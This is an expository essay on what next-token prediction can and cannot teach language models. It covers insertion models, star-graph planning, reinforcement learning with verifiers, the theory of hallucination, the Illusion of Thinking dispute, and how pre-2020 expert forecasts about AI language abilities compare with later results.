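Cao and Vempala think some exponential computation is unavoidable, and they give factoring as the reason. A small checker can multiply the proposed factors and compare the result with the original number, so a model would have to factor the number to pass this check. Their theorem is therefore consistent with the limits proved by Wu and by Lin and colleagues. The theorem is good evidence against the idea that a next-token objective rewards only local fluency, but it does not explain why real models write coherently with a practical amount of computation.

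### Writing in a different order

The factoring problem comes from the order of writing, so one remedy is to let the model choose the order. In 2019, Mitchell Stern and colleagues introduced the Insertion Transformer, which picks both the next token and where to put it. It can write 53 and 61 first, then insert 3233 in front of them. It needs no private memory, because the primes are already in the unfinished text.

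Arnon and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, insertion is strictly more powerful than writing in one direction. Writing from right to left would have been enough for factoring, but for other tasks, no order fixed in advance works. One such task is producing the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Ordinary software does this routinely, but a program that fills in the string in a fixed order cannot reproduce the string's distribution with near-perfect accuracy, even with a small amount of private memory.

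An insertion program can do it for at least some generators. In the construction by Arnon and colleagues, the program writes random bits that determine the seed, then uses the seed to write the rest of the string. It then inserts a random decoy next to each of the original bits, choosing the side at random. The program can read the seed from the string until it adds the decoys, after which the string reveals almost nothing about the seed.

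Insertion has limits as well. If some functions are extremely hard to reverse, an insertion program without memory can't sample every distribution that an ordinary program can. The proof uses a vocabulary that grows exponentially with the length of the text, and Arnon and colleagues do not know whether that growth is necessary.

Diffusion language models need not generate text from left to right. In a common version, the model starts with every token hidden and fills in several positions at each step. It could also fill in the primes before the product. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) proposed diffusion for reasoning and planning, partly because earlier studies had found autoregressive models ill-suited to planning. Those studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about systems that now reason at length before they answer.

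The leading systems of late 2026 are still autoregressive, despite the greater freedom of these alternatives. This is not a fair test of the two approaches, since developers have probably spent far more on left-to-right models. But left-to-right writing also has a practical advantage, because adding a token at the end leaves the transformer's stored vectors for the earlier tokens unchanged, whereas the Insertion Transformer recomputes its vectors after every insertion.

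An autoregressive model can also imitate alternatives to left-to-right writing. Arnon and colleagues describe work by Chenxiao Yang and others in which a model writes pairs of a position and a token, and a simple program assembles them into the finished text. The theorems about left-to-right writing don't cover this method, because the model's output is no longer the finished text. Coding agents work similarly when they edit files. The model writes its commands from left to right, but a command can change any line of the program.

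## What next-token training fails to teach, and what later training adds

A network may be able to represent a solution that its training never finds, because training lowers log loss in small steps that do not lead to every solution. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a puzzle that demonstrates this problem.

LeCun assumes in his argument that the model usually predicts the next token correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training produces an accurate next-token predictor.

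### The star graph

The model receives a shuffled list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and has to write the path from the start to the goal. The links form a star, in which several arms leave the start and never meet. Suppose one arm runs 12 → 7 → 31 → 58, another runs 12 → 44 → 9 → 80, and the goal is 80. The answer is 12, 44, 9, 80. The only choice is which link to take from 12, and working backwards makes it easy, since the only link into 80 comes from 9 and the only link into 9 comes from 44.

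Teacher forcing hides this solution. When the model has to predict 9, it is given the correct 44, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 44. The same lookup gives 80. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once the network has learned the lookup, it has nothing more to learn from the later tokens, and only predicting the 44 still requires planning. To predict it, the network must chain several backward lookups within one forward pass. One wrong link leads to an unrelated node, so a nearly correct method scores no better than a completely wrong one. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, a learner might have to search 100,000 combinations without any sign that it was getting closer.

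Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and the recurrent network Mamba on up to 200,000 such graphs. The models fitted their training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with d arms, they found the right path about one time in d, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

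Two changes to the training helped. The first had the model write the path backwards from the goal, which made every step a simple lookup, and even small models trained from scratch solved the task. The second, called teacherless training, replaced the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data.

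The reversed version also uses ordinary next-token prediction and teacher forcing, so its success narrows the conclusion. The failure occurs only when the answer's first token depends on a long calculation that the text does not show. A chain of thought that traced the path backwards before giving the answer would supply the missing steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan also argue that no outside check could recover a correct plan from a model that had not learned the first step. That is too strong for this puzzle, since a program that rejected wrong paths would find the right one after about five random attempts on a star with five arms.

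Later work has mostly treated the failure as a problem of learning. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that these transformers can express the solution, but leaves open whether teacher forcing can teach it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) shows that next-token training can succeed on star graphs when models memorise a single fixed star in their parameters instead of reading a new one in each prompt. Those models learned to find paths to goals held back from training.

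### Predicting further ahead

Developers can also change the training target and still have the model generate one token at a time. In multi-token prediction, for example, the network has extra outputs during training that predict the second, third or later token ahead.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on star-shaped graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with half a million examples. They explained the improvement with a proof for a simplified two-layer network. The extra output gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches it to attend to the goal, and the second layer then learns to find the node that leads to it.

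The same researchers built a tree that branches at every node, so that copying the next link no longer works. Next-token training then improved with more data and larger models, though multi-token prediction usually did better, by margins that varied greatly between tasks. On small satisfiability problems, accuracy rose from 10 to 87 per cent when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. On Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60 to 65 per cent.

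Another option is to train the network to predict its own next internal vector as well as the next token. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, solved nearly all star graphs this way, including stars with seven arms. But when they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, this method averaged 59.2 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8 for next-token prediction. Multi-token prediction brought no gain on those benchmarks. The weakness that star graphs expose seems to matter much less for ordinary text, at least in models of that size.

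Predicting internal vectors cannot replace log loss by itself. Hong (2026) points out in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that a network that always produces the same internal vector can predict the next vector perfectly, even though that vector carries no information about the next word. Teoh and colleagues therefore kept the next-token loss and added vector prediction to it.

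### The imitation ceiling

A more general objection is that a model trained to reproduce what people write should never write anything better. Yudkowsky's point that predicting text can be harder than writing it removes one reason to expect this, but a model that perfectly predicts an amateur's moves will still play like an amateur if it samples from those predictions.

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them by choosing its most likely move. Suppose many chess players each find the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are spread over a dozen other moves. A model that has learned these frequencies and always picks the most common move will play the best one every time. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on games by players rated no higher than 1000. It played at a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero, where it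 almost always chose its most likely move. This works only when people make different mistakes, because the model will repeat any mistake that most of them make.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a deeper version of the objection in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen as a result. Because the model has no goal in the world, he said, it gets no signal about whether what it did was right and cannot learn from the consequences. He repeated in July 2026 that the models are limited by their lack of goals and rewards, as 金 (2026) reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*.

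This is a fair description of training on a fixed body of text, but it fits current systems less well, and Sutton has acknowledged some of the difference. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divides discovery into producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. Pure generative models lack the evaluation step, but Sutton credited several systems that have it with "true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaProof, which writes formally checked proofs, and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs.

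The remaining dispute is mainly about whether a system must keep learning while it works. Sutton's objection is not to autoregression itself, since Claude Code is built on an autoregressive language model. The Indian Express reported in *Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models* that Sutton left the start-up Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which plans to build an agent that learns in real time without storing old data. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can take notes and read them back, but it does not learn in Sutton's sense.

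### How checkable answers teach

Reinforcement learning provides a goal and consequences, though only during training. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it, before any rescaling.

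A correct answer gets the same reward whether or not a person would have written it, so human performance does not limit the reward. The model does have to succeed sometimes, because if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) examines why reinforcement learning can succeed after next-token training has stalled. The main task was parity, in which the model receives 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. A quarter of the training examples listed the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the model's most likely answer was still no more accurate than chance. With reinforcement learning, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy almost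 immediately, and its responses grew from 1 token to 50.

The model had learned the long method early on. It also reproduced the mix of its training data, working out the product a quarter of the time and guessing otherwise. When sampled at random, it was therefore right

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5=62.5\%$$

of the time. Greedy generation hid this ability. A long answer always begins with the first of the 50 numbers, and half of the short guesses happen to be the same token. After that token, the model should continue with probability 0.25/0.625, or 40 per cent, and stop with probability 60 per cent. A program that always takes the likelier option stops and returns a guess. Stopping is the likelier option whenever fewer than a third of the examples are long, and the experiments showed a threshold at about that point.

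Reinforcement learning raises the share of long answers. In the simplest version that Tsilivis and colleagues analysed, the model trains only on its own correct answers. This keeps all of its long answers but only half of its short ones, so the odds of a long answer double in each round. If long answers start at 25 per cent, they reach 40 per cent after one round, which is already above the threshold. If they start at one in a thousand, they take nine rounds to cross it. For a simplified linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the whole procedure learns parity efficiently, provided that long examples are not exponentially rare. Malach's earlier theorem had assumed that every training example spelled out its steps.

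The pattern also appeared in less artificial tasks. When a model was trained to multiply five-digit numbers and a quarter of the examples showed the working, its greedy accuracy stayed close to zero during next-token training and rose rapidly once reinforcement learning began. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and working shown in only a tenth of the examples, the model never learned from the examples with working, so reinforcement learning could not help.

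### New abilities or old ones

In the parity experiment, the model had the ability before it received any reward. Researchers disagree about how far this is true of mathematics and programming in general. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual puzzles. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version with 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to rarely solved problems,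 and found at least one sound solution to most of them.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering it over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, and training raises that rate to 90 per cent on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average for one attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model has a 99 per cent chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first.

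More recent evidence suggests that the change in behaviour can be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then generated answers with the original model, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the gain.

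That is good evidence that the original model could already carry out most of the steps. It is weaker evidence that training added nothing, because choosing the right step at a few crucial points is a large part of solving a problem. The substitutions also nearly doubled the length of the answers, so they affected much more than the tokens they replaced.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving simple skills can create complex ones the original model lacked. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 per cent, it will solve the problem 61 per cent of the time. No one could have drawn this ability out of the original model by sampling, even if one could say the model had it all along.

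A controlled experiment reconciles many of the conflicting results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew what the training data contained. On problems of those lengths, reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems beyond the original range by as much as 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were already easy, or far out of reach, produced much smaller gains.

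The models still needed enough earlier exposure to a setting for reinforcement learning to work. When the researchers put the same arithmetic into an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the earlier training data, but succeeded at 1 per cent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle. The problems a model never solves are the ones that would extend its abilities, but they provide no reward to learn from.

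Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest updating the set of training problems as the model improves, because problems it could never solve before become occasionally solvable. Repeated rounds could take a model far from the text it started with, wherever a verifier exists and the difficulty rises gradually. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about a single round in the models of 2025, their result does not show a limit to the method. They did not claim that it did, and they proposed longer training and more interaction with an environment as ways to get further.

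### Facts that appear only once

People often describe hallucination, the confident statement of something false, as an unavoidable result of next-token prediction. In 2023, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a version of this claim for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts.

Suppose a body of text mentions people's birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 people's birthdays are mentioned only once. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. A new mention from the same source is much like the removed one, so about 20 per cent of new mentions will give birthdays that the text lacks. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use to guess how many species a survey has missed.

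A model is calibrated if the things to which it gives a certain probability happen about that often. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 per cent of its birthday statements to birthdays it has never met. But it has no way of knowing which of 365 dates is right for a given person, so nearly all of those statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala's bound is, roughly,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\text{facts that appear exactly once}}{\text{all mentions of such facts}}-\text{miscalibration}$$

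The number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. A larger network does not help, because the missing dates are not in its data. The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear many times, so invented references to well-known books need another explanation.

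In 2025, Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang extended the argument to other kinds of error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compared writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them, using the model's own probabilities to sort an even mix of true statements and plausible false ones. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, apart from some correction terms, so a model that cannot distinguish the right birthday from the wrong ones will also write wrong ones.

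None of this applies to a system that can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a database of answers and a calculator that outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, and it does not contradict the bound because it is not calibrated as a model of ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is not inevitable, and blame its persistence partly on how developers score their models.

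Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right then has a higher expected score than silence. (The 0-or-1 reward that teaches mathematics has the same flaw.) Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs three points. A model with confidence c can expect

$$c-3(1-c)=4c-3$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if c is above 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a penalty in their instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer.

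OpenAI's comparison of two of its models shows how much abstaining can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. The newer model gave no more correct answers, but about a third as many wrong ones. An error rate of 26 per cent is still high, and a user who needs the answer gains little from a refusal, though a search tool can often supply the missing fact.

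### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported a different kind of limit in models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty: the Towers of Hanoi, a checker-jumping game, a river crossing and block stacking. A simulator checked every move.

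On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi barely helped. Many readers took these results as evidence that the models did not really reason.

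Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, written with the help of Claude, called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It made three main objections. Some solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and the models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short. The river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, but the test still marked models wrong for not solving them. Models that failed to list every move for 15 discs could write a short program that did. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged mistakes in it, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct.

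The output limit explains less, because a puzzle with eight discs takes 255 moves, which would fill only a few thousand of the 64,000 tokens the models could write. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the tests and found that models still had trouble at around eight discs. However, the models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs when a solution existed. The reported collapse on river crossings was therefore largely a fault in the test, but the collapse on the disc puzzle was real for the models of the time.

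A real collapse need not mean that reasoning has suddenly stopped working, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model makes 99.9 per cent of its moves correctly and never repairs a mistake.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 14 | 16,383 | effectively zero |

Plotted against the number of discs, this looks like a sudden drop, even though the model is equally good at every move. The calculation does not explain all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few such crossings in training, in which case it failed because it did not generalise, not because the solution was too long.

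Later systems followed procedures far past the reported limit on length. MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle, and GPT-5 could keep a running total for more steps than an 11-disc puzzle requires. These results show that a failure at a few hundred steps in June 2025 was not a permanent limit for language models, but they do not test whether a model can devise a plan for an unfamiliar puzzle.

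## What was predicted about language models before 2020

The limit that Shojaee and colleagues reported in June 2025 no longer held within months. One such case is weak evidence about forecasting in general, because it is easy to find forecasts that were too pessimistic or too optimistic. To avoid picking cases that suit a conclusion, this account includes only forecasts that were written before 2020, concern what machines would do with language (including code and written mathematics), and are specific enough for later events to show them wrong.

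Some forecasts that meet this rule were far too high. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. No program came close in 2000. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Turing's date was more than two decades early. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers, but they still typed most of it.

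### The 2016 survey and its score

The best set of forecasts from before 2020 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. In mid-2016, they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences and received 352 responses. The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and each researcher answered questions about a random few.

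Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a feasible task as one that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do in less than a year if it chose to. Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible by fixed dates, which tended to produce later forecasts.

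Levermore (2023) checked the median answers of the respondents who had named years. Because the definition included a year of work, Levermore compared what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. These respondents had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that 10 were, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

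A forecaster can get the total right while being wrong about most of the individual tasks. The Brier score measures accuracy task by task. If pᵢ is the probability that a forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then the score for N events is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always right scores zero.

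Levermore calculated a figure of 0.21 for the 2016 survey. The calculation is easy to break into its parts because Levermore rounded the forecasts to 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Judged feasible | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The total of 6.80, divided by 32, gives 0.21. Six tasks that were achieved early account for 4.86 of the total, or more than 70 per cent. These tasks were writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, explaining the moves in a computer game, transcribing speech, and making a video of a scene from a new angle. All but the last involve language.

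Another posted version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives an overall score of 0.19. Levermore changed two judgments between the versions, but only one affects the overall score. The StarCraft forecast was 50 per cent, so it scores 0.25 whether or not a program has beaten the best players. Counting the explanation of game moves as feasible raises that forecast's score from 0.01 to 0.81, which accounts for the whole difference between the versions.

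Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. But a forecaster who gave every task the same 28 per cent chance, which is 9 in 32, would have scored 0.22. By this measure the researchers had a good sense of how much would happen and only a slight sense of which tasks it would be. (The rounding is a little unfair to them, since it turns a forecast of 45 per cent into one of 10.)

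Their mistakes also varied by type of task. Of the seven tasks with a rounded forecast of 50 per cent, Levermore judged four unmet, three of them games and the fourth folding laundry. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the same pattern in 2023, with language and programming ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics behind them. Whether the researchers of 2016 seem too cautious or too optimistic about AI therefore depends on whether one looks at language tasks or robotics.

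### From school essays to theorems

The forecasts for writing and mathematics are for much later dates. The table gives two published medians for each task, in years from 2016, and the task's status in December 2026.

| Task | Median in AI Impacts | Median in Grace and colleagues | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 7 years (2023) | 9.6 years (2026) | Met in 2023 |
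| Write simple algorithms in Python | 10 years (2026) | 8.2 years (2024) | Met by February 2023 |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 30 years (2046) | 33 years (2049) | Unsettled |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 years (2051) | 33.8 years (2050) | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 50 years (2066) | 43.4 years (2059) | Proofs met, choice of theorems less clear |

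The medians differ because the two publications combined the answers differently. AI Impacts lists the middle answer among people who named years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves across both forms of the question, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Neither method is obviously better, so a claim that experts expected something "by 2026" or "by 2024" should come with its source.

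The researchers' forecasts for essays and simple programs were close. Levermore judged the essay task unmet in February 2023, when ChatGPT's attempts were still mediocre. Two weeks after that review appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Planned Obsolescence noted that it did well even in college courses. In the survey's Python task, the system was to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas a language model's training data usually includes the standard sorting algorithms. This difference matters little for systems that can now finish programming tasks that would take a person days.

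The same researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. This was about 25 years before either median forecast. A year later, AI had settled hundreds of long-standing open problems, so there is no longer any doubt that it can prove theorems worthy of top journals. However, the survey also required the system to come up with the theorems itself, and people posed most of the famous problems that AI settled.

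The respondents also got the order of these tasks wrong. Their raw median forecasts put 28 years between a good school essay and a top Putnam score, but the actual gap was less than three years.

People who gave probabilities for fixed dates were no more accurate. Their median forecast gave AI a 5 per cent chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years, and the same chance for the theorems. A 5 per cent forecast allows for the event, but if the event happens its Brier score is 0.90 (lower is better), more than three times the 0.25 for admitting ignorance with 50 per cent. The two tasks are closely related, so this is nearer to one large mistake than to two independent ones.

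The bestseller is the hardest item to settle. The question was about a novel or short story *good enough* to reach the list, but readers also buy books because of the author's name, the publisher's marketing or simple curiosity, so an AI novel's sales might not reflect its quality. Respondents asked about fixed dates gave a median chance of only 1 per cent that AI could write such a work within ten years.

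### How expectations had moved by 2019

Three years after the first survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated many of its questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) analyses forecasts from 296 authors at the same two conferences. Most answered in September and October 2019, but because of a technical error, some completed a corrected questionnaire in March 2020, still before GPT-3. To make the surveys comparable, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with a new method, which took the median of the parameters that described each person's curve. The often-quoted date of 2059 for a bestseller comes from this reanalysis.

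| Task | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2025 | 2027 |
| Simple Python programs | 2031 | 2028 |
| New York Times bestseller | 2059 | 2034 |
| Putnam competition | 2060 | 2031 |
| Theorems for top journals | 2056 | 2044 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language processing with transformers may explain the new date for a bestseller. The change is more striking because the 2019 question was stricter. Respondents had to predict when someone would achieve the task and make the result public, not when a laboratory could do so. The essay is the exception in the table, but the 2019 task was a ten-page essay for a college class instead of a high-school essay.

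AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 34 years earlier than the 2016 forecast predicted, but only about five years earlier than the 2019 forecast did. The forecasts improved this much before any language model could do competition mathematics.

The evidence that the bestseller forecast shifted is limited. Only 27 people answered the question in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about one time in eighteen. The size of the shift also depends on the averaging method. With the method Grace and colleagues had used, the forecast moved from about 2050 to 2035, a shift of 15 years instead of 25. The evidence is stronger for the Putnam competition, where chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in a hundred.

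Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. Overall, this group did not predict earlier dates than before, and in one comparison of the raw answers its forecasts had moved later. The new dates may therefore come more from newcomers to a fast-growing field than from researchers who changed their minds. That is hard to be sure of, because the raw-answer comparison included only 41 people.

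### Winograd schemas

In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that they thought would demand common sense. Like Mahoney, who had proposed compression, they wanted an alternative to Turing's imitation game, because a program in a conversation can use jokes and evasions to avoid answering. Their test consists of short questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

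The answer is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. Every schema has a pair of words like this, and the examiner picks one at random. The two versions contain almost the same words in the same order, so a program can't choose between the answers by relying on word order or on which nouns usually go together. Levesque and colleagues also rejected schemas with easy associations, such as one saying that women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant. A program can solve that one using only the fact that pills can't be pregnant.

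They called the schemas "Google-proof" because of this design, and predicted that a large collection of English text would probably not help much, provided the answers were not already online. They thought hand-built knowledge and explicit reasoning were most likely to succeed, but were willing to accept statistical methods if those worked better.

For several years the pessimism looked justified. The best program in the first competition, held in 2016, got 58 per cent right, according to the challenge's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Nobody won a prize, and the organisers cancelled the second round.

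The method that eventually worked was simple. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each possible answer and used a language model to compare the results. For example, if the model gives the words "is too big" a probability of 0.02 after "because the trophy" and 0.004 after "because the suitcase", it chooses the trophy. This method used only next-token prediction and got about 64 per cent of 273 schemas right. GPT-2 reached about 71 per cent the following year.

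Later in 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 new problems of this kind. After training on them, the language model RoBERTa answered 90 per cent of the original schemas correctly, which was close to human performance, about three years after the failed competition.

In April 2020, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) still described the schemas as in principle requiring a deep understanding of the text and its situation. Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote that review and, within two years, another titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

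What the models had learned was less clear. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that the usual scoring was too generous, so they gave a model credit only when it got both versions of a sentence right. A program that always answers "the trophy" scores 50 per cent under the usual rule and zero under theirs. Popular models without special training did no better than chance on this stricter test, which suggests that much of the success of 2019 came from training on similar problems. Larger models made this explanation less important. GPT-4 got 87.5 per cent of WinoGrande problems right with five examples in its prompt, while people got 94 per cent.

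Levesque and colleagues were right that simple word associations would fail, as the 2016 competition confirmed, but they underestimated the value of a large body of text. They argued that a reader needs background knowledge missing from the sentence. A language model can get such knowledge from other sentences.

### Three sceptics

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tested machine translation in a January 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*. He gave Google Translate an English passage about a couple who had his and hers of everything, including cars and towels. In French, the word for "his" or "her" depends on the gender of the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote the equivalent of "his car and his car" and lost the distinction between the owners. A human translator would notice the problem and add "à lui" and "à elle".

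Hofstadter wrote that machines would translate jokes, novels and poems well only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people. He didn't claim this was impossible, but he wrote that it was still extremely far away. The researchers in the 2016 survey were more hopeful about ordinary translation. Their median forecast for when machines would match an untrained bilingual person was 7 years as reported by AI Impacts and 8 years as reported by Grace and colleagues, though in early 2023 Levermore thought machines had still not met that standard.

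Chatbots soon translated the his-and-hers passage correctly, and they can explain why the French needs the extra words. Hofstadter had used the passage as an example of what a program without understanding could not do, but developers did not have to give chatbots human experiences for them to succeed. Poetry is harder to judge, since good translators disagree about it too. By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about the pace of progress. Planned Obsolescence quotes him as saying that he had expected it to take "hundreds of years" to reach anything like a human mind, and that the acceleration had caught him completely off guard.

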